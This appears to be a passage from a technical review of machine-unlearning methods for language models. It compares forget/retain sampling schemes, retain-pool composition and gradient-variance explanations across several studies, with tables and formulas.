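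*GRACE* provides some evidence on equal numbers, since its forget and retain sets each have 100 examples for the Harry Potter books and 200 for hazardous biology. Training lasted 200 steps with a batch size of 8, roughly four times as many updates as one-to-one sampling made in the 2025 comparison. Average forget quality, the paper's own measure of forgetting, was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all four unlearning methods, including GD and NPO. So a small retain set does not by itself prevent a high forgetting score.

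However, this score is easier to raise than FE because it is one minus the harmonic mean of ROUGE-L and answer probability, which approaches 1 when either measure approaches 0. The hypothetical model that refuses every question and has an FE of 0.75 would have a forget quality of 0.96. The results in *GRACE* therefore don't show that equal-sized sets would have matched cyclic or modular sampling on FE.

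*GRACE* also reports standard deviations for model utility, which the 2025 comparison lacks, but they seem to describe the difference between two datasets, not how much a score would change if someone repeated the same run. For SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no reference model, utility on Llama was 0.57 on the biology data and 0.48 on the Harry Potter data. The mean and standard deviation of these two numbers are 0.525 and 0.064, exactly the values *GRACE* reports.

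## Why the schemes differ: repetitions, pairing and retain coverage

Over four epochs, one-to-one sampling used each forget example four times, while cyclic sampling used each about 73 times. This difference alone could explain why cyclic sampling produced so much more forgetting. But the schemes also differ in how much of the retain set they use and in which examples share an update.

### Four presentations or seventy-three

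Bushipaka and colleagues do not report how much training each scheme involved, but the totals follow from the sizes of the two sets, the number of epochs and the batch size of eight pairs:

| Scheme | Epochs | Pairs | Updates (approx.) | Presentations per forget example | Retain coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, fixed | 4 | 392 | 49 | 4 | 5.4% |
| One-to-one, random | 4 | 392 | 49 | 4 | about 20% |
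| One-to-one, random | 100 | 9,800 | 1,225 | 100 | over 99% |
| Cyclic | 4 | 7,204 | 900 | 73.5 | 100% |
| Modular | 4 | 7,204 | 900 | 73.5 on average | 100% |

A footnote reports the best available test of longer training, in which Bushipaka and colleagues kept increasing the number of epochs for DPO with random one-to-one sampling. FE rose from 0.36 after four epochs to 0.79 after 100, and MU-T rose from 0.71 to 0.78. That FE is above cyclic sampling's 0.70 and just below modular sampling's 0.82, and the MU-T is within 0.02 of theirs. Longer training therefore closed 0.43 of the 0.46 gap in FE between random one-to-one and modular sampling.

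Bushipaka and colleagues conclude otherwise. They acknowledge that more epochs might improve forgetting, but point out that cyclic and modular sampling already do better in the same number of epochs. That is true, but an epoch of cyclic sampling contains 18 times as many pairs. The 100-epoch run contained only 36% more pairs than four epochs of cyclic sampling.

An exact comparison would need the one-to-one score at 73 or 74 epochs, which is not reported. If FE rose in a straight line between epochs 4 and 100, it would have been about 0.67 by then, and if it rose quickly and then leveled off, it would have been higher. Either estimate is close to cyclic sampling's 0.70, so there is little sign that one-to-one sampling is worse at forgetting when the number of presentations is equal. Modular sampling still did better, reaching 0.82 with about a quarter fewer pairs than the 100-epoch run. This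 comparison rests on single runs with one loss.

There is no such long run for GD or NPO. However, Bushipaka and colleagues also tried cyclic sampling with smaller retain sets, and a smaller retain set means fewer repetitions of the forget set. The table shows FE against the number of presentations, which again comes from arithmetic:

| Sampling and retain data | Presentations | GD | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
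| Random one-to-one | 4 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Cyclic, direct neighbors and general knowledge | 26.8 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Cyclic, indirect neighbors and general knowledge | 58.7 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Cyclic, full retain set | 73.5 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

All three losses produced far more forgetting with 27 presentations than with four. Beyond 27, only DPO kept improving, and it had leveled off by 59. Bushipaka and colleagues had expected the larger set of indirect neighbors to increase forgetting because it repeats the forget examples more often, and were surprised when forgetting fell with GD and NPO. GD had little room left to improve, and NPO's updates shrink as the answers become less likely. The type of retain data also changes from row to row, so NPO's drop from 0.71 to 0.60 may have nothing to do with repetition. Still, four presentations seem too few for any of these losses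 at the settings used.

Bushipaka and colleagues suggest repetition as a possible reason why cyclic and modular sampling are more stable, and leave the question for future research. They compare it to a language model's original training, where the model is more likely to memorize a text that appears more often. The analogy may hold, but at a fixed batch size more presentations also mean more updates. These runs can't show whether the model needs to see the same examples again or just needs more or larger training steps.

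### The retain loss slows forgetting

Repetition matters partly because the retain loss works against forgetting. One row in the results is labeled only "DPO" and has an FE of 0.70 and an MU-T of 0.47. The rows below it name a retain set, so this one is probably DPO without retain data, although Bushipaka and colleagues do not say so.

If that run also lasted four epochs, the model saw each forget example only four times and still matched the FE of cyclic sampling. With random one-to-one sampling, the model also saw each example four times, but FE reached only 0.36. Training without retain data also made the true answers much less likely, with a perplexity of 16,643 on the forget set, compared with 66 for random one-to-one sampling.

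A plausible reason is that DPO can lower its forget loss quickly by making the model refuse almost everything, which would also explain the poor MU-T. Retain examples penalize this shortcut, so the model has to learn to refuse questions about Varchi while still answering questions about Leonardo Bruni, which takes more updates. One-to-one sampling over four epochs adds this constraint but allows few updates to satisfy it.

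The effect of repetition therefore depends on how much the retain loss limits it. A hundred presentations with retain data gave an FE of 0.79 without lowering MU-T, while four presentations without retain data appear to have given an FE of 0.70 and lowered MU-T by 0.26.

### How much of the retain set the model sees

Retain coverage under fixed one-to-one sampling stays at 5.4% however long training lasts. If the list is grouped by person, the first 98 examples cover only one or two of the 20 forgotten people, because each person has about 75 linked retain examples on average.

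Under random one-to-one sampling, the expected coverage after $E$ epochs is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{98}{1801}\right)^{E}$$

This gives about 361 different retain examples after four epochs, and all but about seven of the 1,801 after 100 epochs. The long run increased both coverage and repetition, so it cannot separate their effects. Running the fixed version for 100 epochs would have kept coverage at 5.4%, but Bushipaka and colleagues do not report such a run.

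Over four epochs, the random version covers nearly four times as much of the retain set as the fixed one but does not score consistently better. This is weak evidence that coverage doesn't matter, because the model had barely changed and there was little damage for the extra retain data to prevent.

Coverage probably matters more for utility than for forgetting, since retain examples enter training only through the term that preserves knowledge. The MU-T scores fit this. In the long one-to-one run, MU-T rose to 0.78, close to 0.80 for cyclic sampling and 0.79 for modular sampling. All three runs used nearly the whole retain set, but they also trained on each retain example about four or five times on average, so the repetition could have raised the scores as well.

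### What pairing can change

Cyclic and modular sampling both use the whole retain set and the same number of pairs, so coverage and total repetition can't explain the difference between them. Bushipaka and colleagues explain it by saying that related pairs produce more consistent updates. This is a claim about variance, meaning how much the gradient differs from one batch to the next. Some algebra shows when the explanation would hold.

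Let $g_f$ be the gradient of the ordinary training loss on a forget example, and $g_r$ the gradient on its retain partner. Under GD, a pair contributes $g_r-g_f$. If a scheme picks forget example $i$ with probability $p_i$ and retain example $j$ with probability $q_j$, the average contribution for a given state of the model is

$$\mathbb{E}[g_r-g_f]=\sum_j q_j\,g_{r,j}-\sum_i p_i\,g_{f,i}$$

The formula doesn't depend on which forget example is paired with which retain example. As long as each example appears as often under one scheme as under the other, pairing cannot change the average gradient. The same holds for NPO and DPO, because their forget terms don't depend on the paired retain example, and Bushipaka and colleagues add the retain loss with equal weight.

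Pairing can change the variance:

$$\text{Var}(g_r-g_f)=\text{Var}(g_r)+\text{Var}(g_f)-2\,\text{Cov}(g_r,g_f)$$

With many parameters, the variance here is the average squared distance from the mean gradient, and the covariance is the average inner product of the two paired gradients' deviations from their means. Random pairing makes the covariance zero. Related pairs reduce the variance if their covariance is positive and increase the variance if their covariance is negative.

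Suppose a model has a single parameter. The gradient is 1 for a forget example about Varchi and 2 for a retain example linked to him. For the poet Ted Kooser, the two gradients are 5 and 6. Each pair contributes its retain gradient minus its forget gradient, so the contributions are 1 and 1 if each person's examples are paired together, and 5 and −3 if the pairs are crossed. The average is 1 in both cases, but the variance is 0 with related pairs and 16 with crossed pairs. Random pairing gives a variance of 8.

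Real gradients won't cancel this neatly. If forget and retain gradients vary equally and related pairs have a correlation of 0.3, related pairing cuts the variance by 30%. Increasing the batch from 8 random pairs to 11 or 12 would have about the same effect. Pairing can help less as batches grow, because the variance shrinks under both schemes and reaches zero when a batch contains the entire dataset.

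The order of the batches matters too. The calculation assumes that each batch mixes pairs about different people. If modular sampling presents the pairs one person at a time, about nine batches in a row will concern Varchi, and the next nine or so someone else. Successive batches about one person may be similar, but the gradient would vary more over the whole epoch than if the pairs were shuffled. Bushipaka and colleagues do not say whether they shuffled the pairs.

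The effect of pairing also depends on the optimizer. With plain gradient descent, the average update is proportional to the average gradient. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Noise raises the average square and so makes the steps smaller. In the one-parameter example with one pair per batch, random pairing gives an average gradient of 1 and an average square of 9, so the typical step is a third of the learning rate. Related pairing gives 1 for both, so the step is the full learning rate. With eight random pairs per batch, the step would be about 0.7 of the learning rate.

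Under Adam, related pairs could therefore both steady and speed up training, which might produce more forgetting in the same number of epochs. Bushipaka and colleagues do not name their optimizer, so this is only a possible explanation for modular sampling's advantage with DPO.

### What gradient studies show

The variance explanation requires related forget and retain examples to have more similar gradients than unrelated ones do. Two other studies compared the gradients of forget and retain data, but neither examined related pairs.

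Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, unlearned 5% of TOFU's authors from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The cosine between the gradients of the unlearning loss and the retain loss stayed negative throughout training for gradient ascent, a weighted version of gradient ascent, and NPO. A step that lowers the unlearning loss therefore tends to raise the retain loss.

*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (Cai, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a positive cosine in every setting measured, with high values on TOFU. The two results have opposite signs because Cai and colleagues used the gradient of the ordinary forget loss, which gradient ascent and NPO reverse. The results still agree. In both studies, changes that would help a model learn the forget data would also help it with the retain data, so reversing them harms its performance on the retain data.

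This overlap is between gradients averaged over batches, so it doesn't show that pairing related examples helps. In the one-parameter example, all four gradients are positive, so the forget and retain data overlap however the examples are paired. The benefit of related pairs depends on whether Varchi's forget gradient is more similar to the gradients of his own neighbors than to those of Kooser's neighbors. This can't be tested on TOFU because the dataset records no links between its authors.

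Wang and colleagues reduce the conflict directly. When the unlearning gradient $g_u$ points against the retain gradient $g_r$, their method removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_u=g_u-\frac{\langle g_u,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

where $\langle g_u,g_r\rangle$ is the inner product of the two gradients. The corrected gradient is at right angles to $g_r$, so a small step along it leaves the retain loss roughly unchanged. On the 5% TOFU task, this raised the model utility score from 0 to 0.52 for gradient ascent, but only from 0.55 to 0.56 for GD, which already has a retain loss. All four sampling schemes in the 2025 comparison use a retain loss too, so there may be less conflict left for a better arrangement of the data to remove.

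Small retain batches give a noisy estimate of $g_r$, which Wang and colleagues try to steady with a moving average over recent batches. The averaging did not always help: as they raised the weight of the newest batch from 0.01 to 0.99, utility rose from 0.45 to 0.58 with gradient ascent and from 0.47 to 0.54 with NPO. Older gradients come from earlier states of the model, and using them seems to have hurt utility more than the noise reduction helped. Related pairs would avoid that problem, since both gradients come from the current model.

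Cai and colleagues tested the effect of noise more directly by changing the size of the retain batch. Their method, ROSU, searches for changes that increase the forget loss while leaving the retain loss unchanged to a first approximation, so it needs a good estimate of the retain gradient. They ran these tests only on image classifiers, although they used language models in other experiments.

One test used fixed classifiers and drew 500 pairs of forget and retain batches for each retain batch size from 128 to 8,192. With larger retain batches, the chosen direction was closer to perpendicular to the gradient of the full retain set. Another test involved training with retain batches of 64 to 512 images. Small batches weakened retention and often further reduced accuracy on the forgotten images when the task was to forget a random tenth of the images, where the forget and retain gradients overlap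 strongly. Every batch size worked for forgetting a whole class, where the overlap is low, and the smallest mainly caused temporary drops in retention.

Less noise therefore tended to come with better retention and somewhat less forgetting in the tests with high overlap. Modular sampling shows the same pattern relative to cyclic sampling under GD, but under DPO it mainly improves forgetting. The image tests are only indirect evidence because they used another unlearning method and much larger batches, but nothing in them suggests that noise reduction alone would produce the DPO result.

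### Some people get more forgetting than others

The argument that pairing leaves the average gradient unchanged assumes that each example appears equally often under both schemes. Cyclic sampling shows the forget examples almost equally often. If it restarts the list in each epoch, 37 of the 98 forget examples appear 19 times per epoch and the other 61 appear 18 times. Modular sampling can be much less even, because how often it shows a person's forget examples depends on how much retain data that person has.

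On average, a person in the 2025 data has about five forget examples and 75 linked retain examples. The general-knowledge examples cause each forget example to be presented about three more times per epoch. Suppose two people have five forget examples each, but one has 40 linked retain examples and the other has 110. Over four epochs, modular sampling would present each forget example about 44 times for the first person and 100 times for the second. Cyclic sampling would present each forget example about 73 times for both people.

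Part of this imbalance comes from differences in the length of Wikipedia pages. Bushipaka and colleagues asked a language model for at least two questions on each section of the pages about people in the same field as the person to be forgotten. Longer pages therefore tend to yield more retain examples, and the model gets more training to forget a person when others in that person's field have long pages.

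Modular sampling changes the probabilities $p_i$ in the earlier formula, so its higher FE under DPO can't be attributed to pairing alone. The uneven weights could also have lowered the average. DPO gained a lot between 4 and 59 presentations and little after that, so one person may lose more from having fewer presentations than another gains from having more. If the people who are hardest to forget have the most retain data, the uneven weights would raise the average instead.

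The results for individual people offer some evidence that frequency does not explain everything. Modular and cyclic sampling have the same average number of presentations, so if modular sampling gives some people more, it must give others fewer. Yet all 20 people reportedly improved with DPO and NPO. If so, even people with fewer presentations improved, possibly because of related pairing, though some of the gains could be due to chance. Bushipaka and colleagues plot the number of retain examples for each person but do not report whether the people with the most retain data gained the most from modular sampling.

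## Which retain examples protect the model

A sampling scheme can select only from the retain examples that someone has collected. No retain loss directly covers knowledge outside this pool. The model keeps that knowledge if unlearning happens not to affect it, or if training on the pool also preserves it.

Gradients show when that side effect occurs. Let $u$ be a fact in neither set and $g_u$ the gradient of the model's loss on it. Under GD with plain gradient descent, one small step with learning rate η changes that loss by roughly

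$$\Delta L_u \approx \eta\left(\langle g_u, g_f\rangle - \langle g_u, g_r\rangle\right)$$

The term with $g_f$ is the damage from forgetting, and the term with $g_r$ is the protection from the retain example. A retain example therefore protects an outside fact to the extent that their gradients point the same way. Training on "In which country is Florence?" may help the model keep other facts about Florence without helping it keep Leonardo Bruni's year of birth.

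Nobody can compute these gradients for every fact a model knows, so researchers estimate which facts are at risk using proxies such as a shared topic, the same wording, or closeness in the model's internal representations.

### Direct, indirect and balanced pools

Bushipaka and colleagues ran cyclic sampling with three smaller pools: direct neighbors, indirect neighbors, and a balanced mix with equal numbers of both for each person. The direct and indirect pools also included the general-knowledge questions. The balanced pool's size is an estimate that assumes it included them too. The results below list FE first and MU-T second, and include the full retain set for comparison.

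| Pool | Examples | Updates (approx.) | GD | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 657 | 330 | 0.96 / 0.34 | 0.57 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| Balanced | about 1,020 | 510 | 0.97 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.74 |
| Indirect | 1,437 | 720 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.60 / 0.78 |
| Full | 1,801 | 900 | 0.97 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.78 |

The choice of pool matters most under GD. With only direct neighbors, MU-T fell by more than half, and it was below 0.20 for 10 of the 20 people. With indirect neighbors, it fell only to 0.65. Bushipaka and colleagues conclude that larger and more diverse sets preserve performance better.

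The indirect pool was larger, so it also led to more than twice as many updates as the direct pool. It did far less damage, even though more updates should do more damage because GD's forget loss has no lower bound. Either the type of data made a difference or the extra retain steps outweighed the extra forget steps, and these runs can't separate the two.

The test set also favors the indirect pool. More than a third of its questions are about indirect neighbors, and the language model that wrote the indirect training questions also wrote these, using the same prompt. A model trained on the direct pool never saw questions of this kind during unlearning. Because MU-T combines results from all the test questions, it can't show whether the direct pool protected facts about places like Florence while the model lost facts about other historians.

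On the general exam, however, GD with the indirect pool scored 8.40%, the lowest of any run and well below the 12.42% before unlearning. The exam is a weak measure here, but the drop suggests that a pool can preserve performance on questions similar to its own without protecting other abilities.

Bushipaka and colleagues recommend mixing neighbor types, but the results for the balanced pool give little support for this. Under GD, its FE is the highest of the three smaller pools, but its MU-T is 0.10 below that of the indirect pool. Under DPO, it has the highest MU-T of the three and no more forgetting than the direct pool. Under NPO, it falls between the other two on both scores. Averaged over the losses, it has the lowest FE, at 0.72, and a middling MU-T of 0.69, against 0.73 for the indirect pool. Bushipaka and colleagues themselves write that the balanced pool failed to improve FE and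 MU-T.

The full retain set is better evidence for mixing. It does at least as well as the indirect pool on both scores under GD and NPO, and under DPO its FE is only 0.01 lower while its MU-T is 0.03 higher. But it is the largest pool, so its small lead could come from more data or more updates.

The DPO column also gives some reason to doubt that repetition explains forgetting. If the estimate of the balanced pool's size is right, training with that pool used each forget example about 42 times, compared with 27 times for the direct pool, but FE was 0.57 with both.

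### Questions of the same form

Bushipaka and colleagues did not test a separate syntactic neighbor set. The idea comes from Chang and Lee (2025), who suspected in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* that researchers had been checking the wrong facts for damage. If a model unlearns J. K. Rowling's birth date, it might lose Nelson Mandela's birth date sooner than facts about other writers.

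They built a set of such questions as follows:

1. GPT-4o replaces names, dates, organizations, titles and awards in each question with a placeholder. "What year did Michael Crichton graduate from Harvard Medical School?" becomes "What year did X graduate from X?"
2. A program computes how similar each pair of masked forget questions is.
3. Forget questions with a similarity of at least 0.75 form a cluster, which counts only if it has three or more members.
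4. GPT-4o fills the masked questions with names that appear in none of the other sets.
5. Chang and Lee keep the new questions that the model answers correctly before unlearning.

The similarity comes from the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one question into the other:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer question}}$$

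"When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" differ by two characters out of 17, so their similarity is 0.88. "In what year was X born?" asks for nearly the same thing as "When was X born?", but their similarity is only 0.58. The measure therefore captures wording more than grammar or meaning. Chang and Lee used only direct and indirect neighbors whose similarity to the forget questions was 0.4 or less, so that the sets would not overlap in form.

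They made Llama 3 8B forget ten famous people, using 150 forget questions, and separately made Llama 2 7B forget the smallest TOFU forget set. They compared gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and ordinary training on refusals, at first without any retain data. Unlike Bushipaka and colleagues, they adjusted the learning rate and number of epochs so that every method caused roughly the same amount of forgetting. The table shows the percentage drop in utility on each neighbor set, calculated from their scores. TOFU has no direct neighbors.

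| Data and method | Direct | Indirect | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous people, gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 |
| Famous people, NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 |
| Famous people, refusals | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| Famous people, DPO | 76 | 70 | 82 |
| TOFU, gradient ascent | – | 42 | 35 |
| TOFU, NPO | – | 61 | 61 |
| TOFU, refusals | – | 71 | 64 |
| TOFU, DPO | – | 55 | 42 |

For the famous people, syntactic neighbors lost the most under every method. Direct and indirect neighbors fared about the same, except under DPO. Questions that shared both form and topic with the forget set did worst.

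Chang and Lee write that TOFU shows the same pattern, but in their TOFU results, scores for syntactic neighbors fell less than scores for indirect ones under three methods and by the same amount under NPO. TOFU's two neighbor sets have only 34 questions each, too few to establish either pattern firmly, but the claim that syntactic neighbors always lose the most is supported only by results from one set of ten people.

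To test whether wording alone was responsible, Chang and Lee had GPT-4o paraphrase every question three ways. Under gradient ascent, syntactic neighbors still lost 56% of their score, compared with 49% for questions of a different form. The scores after unlearning were almost the same, at 0.310 and 0.313, but the syntactic questions had the larger drop because they started higher, at 0.702 against 0.617.

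If the extra damage survives paraphrasing, the cause is probably something other than form. Questions that share the form "When was X born?" also all ask for a birth date. Unlearning several birth dates could weaken the model's ability to recall birth dates in general, whatever the wording. Chang and Lee accept that semantic relations play a part, but they did not test questions that share a form but ask for unrelated facts.

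They also compared syntactic neighbors by subject. Under gradient ascent, utility fell by 51% on questions about people and by 79% to 84% on questions about companies, products, creative works and fictional characters. They take this as evidence that topic is not important, since the forgotten entities were all people. But the scores need rechecking, because NPO's scores on all four nonhuman categories match gradient ascent's to three decimal places, and DPO's score on people is 0.721 here but 0.135 in the main results.

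A last test measured the size of the gradients as the model unlearned one group of similar questions. The gradients on other questions of that form grew faster than those on questions of a different form. This suggests, but doesn't show, that unlearning one birth date makes the model forget another, because the damage to a fact outside that group also depends on the direction of the gradients, which the test didn't measure.

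### Which neighbors work best as retain data

The most damaged examples need not be the most useful ones to train on. Chang and Lee therefore repeated the experiment on famous people with each neighbor set in turn as the retain data. The table gives the average drop in utility over the four methods, with the ordinary training loss on the retain data:

| Retain data | Drop on direct (%) | Drop on indirect (%) | Drop on syntactic (%) |
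|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 57 | 66 |
| Direct | 50 | 50 | 61 |
| Indirect | 57 | 55 | 62 |
| Syntactic | 54 | 50 | 47 |

Syntactic neighbors protected syntactic questions better than the other pools did, by an average of 14.7 percentage points. They protected indirect neighbors as well as the direct pool did, and direct neighbors slightly less well. Chang and Lee also tried a retain loss that keeps the model's output distribution close to the original. With this loss, syntactic neighbors were the best retain data for all three types, although their advantage on syntactic questions shrank to about 7 points.

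Using indirect neighbors as retain examples barely helped preserve performance, even on other indirect neighbors. This conflicts with the 2025 comparison, where they make up most of the retain set and appear to protect utility well. The two studies differ in their data, their methods and how they control forgetting, so the conflict has several possible causes.

The 14.7 points are an average over uneven results. Under NPO with the ordinary retain loss, utility on syntactic questions was 0.374 with the syntactic pool and 0.409 with the indirect pool, the reverse of the general pattern. Chang and Lee also list only one set of questions of each type and do not describe splitting it into training and test questions. If they tested on the questions they had trained on, the result partly reflects the model's recent training on those questions.

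The retain data of Bushipaka and colleagues probably contain few syntactic neighbors by Chang and Lee's definition. Bushipaka and colleagues told the model that wrote the questions to use an interrogative form, then measured an average similarity of 0.4 to the forget questions. Chang and Lee would class a pair with that score as different in form. But Bushipaka and colleagues do not mention masking names, and masking would usually raise the score.

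### SUITE and the edge of the forget set

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as one of generalization in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. The forget set is small, but the retain data must represent everything else the model has learned. Without retain examples just outside the forget set, training provides no signal for where forgetting should stop.

Their dataset, SUITE, has four topics to forget: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic they wrote questions on 25 facts and a much wider range of retain questions. For the Challenger disaster, the retain questions include:

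- **Semantic neighbors**, in 16 tiers by closeness to the topic. Tier 0 covers other facts about the shuttle Challenger, such as the year of its first flight. Higher tiers move on to the shuttle Columbia, other space missions and other accidents.
- **Syntactic neighbors**, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 meters.
- **Lexical neighbors**, which share a word with the topic but have nothing else to do with it. One asks for the depth of Challenger Deep, in the Pacific.
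- **General knowledge**, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination.

The training data contain half the questions in tiers 0 to 10, half the syntactic and lexical questions and a third of the general ones. The test data contain the remaining questions and all of tiers 11 to 15, so they include topics that never appear in training.

To see what an ordinary retain set misses, Peleg and colleagues first unlearned the Challenger disaster with a reduced version of the data. It followed the design of an earlier benchmark, with plain forget questions and retain questions on related topics only. The table shows the percentage of test questions that Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly:

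| | General | Syntactic | Lexical | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–5 | Tiers 6–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 86 | 36 | 70 | 44 | 36 | 48 |
| After GD | 64 | 6 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| After NPO | 85 | 26 | 58 | 16 | 21 | 38 |

GD erased everything the model knew about the shuttle itself. NPO left general knowledge almost intact, but the model lost nearly two-thirds of its correct answers in tier 0. Peleg and colleagues call this over-forgetting. Some of the damage was tied to single words. Asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger", the GD model answered S. After RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on forget data, the damage affected every capitalized "Challenger" but never the lowercase "challenger".

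The experiment used an existing benchmark design that tests retention on the training questions, and this hid the damage. Under NPO, accuracy on those questions rose from 28% to 77%, while accuracy on new questions from the same tiers fell from 36% to 21%. The model had learned the retain answers without keeping the surrounding knowledge.

These results also weaken the case for syntax as the main cause of damage. Under NPO, the model lost 28% of its accuracy on syntactic questions and 42% on tiers 1 to 5, even though the training data covered those tiers and included no syntactic neighbors. Under GD, it lost more on syntactic questions (83%) than on tiers 1 to 5 (62%). Which kind of neighbor suffers more seems to depend on the loss function and the data, so a pool with only one kind is risky.

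Training on the full SUITE data worked considerably better than training on the reduced data. Overall retain accuracy after GD rose from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% before unlearning. NPO's retain accuracy fell slightly, from 41% to 40%, but the share of target facts that at least one question could still elicit fell from 96% to 12%. Forgetting improved for every method except RMU.

SUITE adds both the new retain categories and reverse forget questions, which name the fact and ask for the topic. Because the comparison changes all of these at once, it can't show how much each category contributed, or whether a larger set of ordinary semantic neighbors would have done as well.

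Protection was also weaker close to the target. Peleg and colleagues then unlearned all four topics in sequence with the full data. Under GD, accuracy fell from 57% to 47% on the distant tiers 11 to 15, which the training data excluded, but from 44% to 17% on tier 0, which it included. Even JensUn++, their own method and the best at preserving tier 0, lost about 5 points there. A retain pool can seemingly protect distant topics it doesn't contain and still fall short on the closest ones.

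Peleg and colleagues also pair each retain question with a forget question in the same format, for example a fill-in-the-blank question with another. They report that this improved every method. The result is some independent evidence that the arrangement of pairs can matter, but it doesn't directly support modular sampling, which pairs by person instead of by format.

### Drawing nearby examples more often

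Once a pool exists, a sampler can still favor the examples most at risk. Adaptive Neighborhood Sampling does this without sorting neighbors into types. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces it as part of a larger method that unlearns by reinforcement learning, rewarding or penalizing the model's own answers.

Before training, the model processes every example once and turns it into a vector $h$, its internal representation of that example. The distance of a retain example from the forget set is

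$$d=\sqrt{(h-\mu_f)^{\top}\,\Sigma_f^{-1}\,(h-\mu_f)}$$

where $\mu_f$ is the mean of the forget vectors and $\Sigma_f$ describes how they spread in each direction. This is the Mahalanobis distance. A deviation counts for less in directions where the forget examples already vary a lot. Xu and colleagues chose it because it separated forget from retain examples better than ordinary distance or cosine distance.

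They then rank the $n$ retain examples from nearest to farthest. The example with rank $r$ gets the weight

$$w = 1+b\cdot\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{r}{\lceil a n\rceil}\right)$$

and the sampler draws each example with a probability proportional to its weight. Here $a$ is the share of the pool that counts as nearby and $b$ sets the extra weight. The brackets mean rounding up.

For a pool of 1,801 examples (the size of the 2025 retain set), with $a$ at 10% and $b$ at 3, the nearest example has a weight of 3.98, the 91st has 2.49, and all from the 181st onward have 1. The nearest tenth of the pool then receives about 22% of the draws. The scheme therefore samples examples near the forget set more often, but can still draw any example in the pool.

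The scheme assumes that unlearning harms the model's performance most on nearby retain examples. To test this, Xu and colleagues compared the model's answers before and after unlearning, and found that answers to closer retain examples changed more. The ranking also barely changed during training, so calculating it once at the start is enough.

They tested it on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, with Llama 3 8B and two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The forget and retain scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, so lower is better for forgetting and higher for retention:

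| | Retain | Forget | Forget, adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, uniform draws | 61.6 | 24.0 | 26.8 |
| PPO, nearby examples favored | 67.7 | 23.7 | 32.5 |
| GRPO, uniform draws | 65.3 | 22.1 | 31.5 |
| GRPO, nearby examples favored | 71.1 | 22.6 | 34.0 |

Retention improved by about 6 points under both algorithms, and the overall forget score barely changed. But adversarial questions extracted more of the answers the model was meant to forget. One possible reason is that facts close to the target help the model reconstruct it, so retaining them may also make the target easier to recover. Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the settings, where raising $b$ too far weakened forgetting and raising $a$ too far reduced the focus on nearby examples.

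The gain is easy to overstate. The retain score was 87.6 before unlearning, so most of the damage remained. The method that Xu and colleagues started from already scored 71.9 under GRPO. Two other changes to it improved forgetting but lowered retention, and the new sampling restored most of the lost retention. Xu and colleagues tested the sampling only on top of these changes and did not try it with GD, NPO or DPO and a fixed list of pairs.

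### When 25 texts seem to be enough

One result in *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes all this effort over the retain pool look unnecessary. *RA²* removed hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, using ordinary Wikipedia text as retain data. Cutting the retain data from 500 texts to 25 lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 56.56% to 56.03%.

The way RA² uses the data partly explains this. It collects 5,000 internal states, called anchors, from the retain text and pulls the states of forget text toward the nearest anchors. Another loss term keeps the model's processing of retain text close to the original. Every token produces a state, so 25 texts can supply all 5,000 anchors if each contributes 200 tokens. Counting texts therefore understates how much retain data this method has. A question-and-answer pair about Varchi's birthplace supplies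 far fewer tokens than one of these texts and covers much narrower knowledge.

MMLU also doesn't test the area where the pool matters most. Ling and colleagues placed a hazardous question before a harmless MMLU question and scored only the answer to the harmless one. Before unlearning, the accuracy of Zephyr 7B, an open model, was 58.1% on plain MMLU and 55.9% with the hazardous prefix. After RMU, accuracy was still 56.5% on plain MMLU but fell to 29.5% with the prefix, not much better than guessing among four options. With RA², accuracy was 56.6% on plain MMLU and 42.2% with the prefix.

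In a simpler case, the model after RMU correctly answered which pigment makes plants green, but it produced gibberish when a preface mentioning biosecurity came before the question.

Their other experiments suggest that using less retain data, or giving it less weight, can do this kind of damage. Reducing the anchors from 5,000 to 512 left plain MMLU accuracy at 56.6% but lowered accuracy with the hazardous prefix from 43.0% to 37.7%. Weakening the loss on retain text lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on plain MMLU and by 13.7 points with the prefix. A nearly unchanged MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that 25 texts protect as much as 500. It is even weaker evidence when unlearning a person, because the knowledge at risk includes facts about a birthplace or a colleague that a general exam hardly tests.

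## Sampling in chunks and at fixed forget-to-retain ratios

In the 2025 comparison, each epoch covers the whole forget set under every scheme. Chunked sampling instead splits the forget set into parts and completes all the epochs on one part before starting the next.

### Forgetting 128 texts in four parts

Jang and colleagues tried this in 2022 with plain gradient ascent and no retain data. They used three sizes of GPT-Neo, an open language model, and a forget set of 200-token passages that these models had memorized. They stopped training once the model could reproduce the passages no better than an average text it had never seen.

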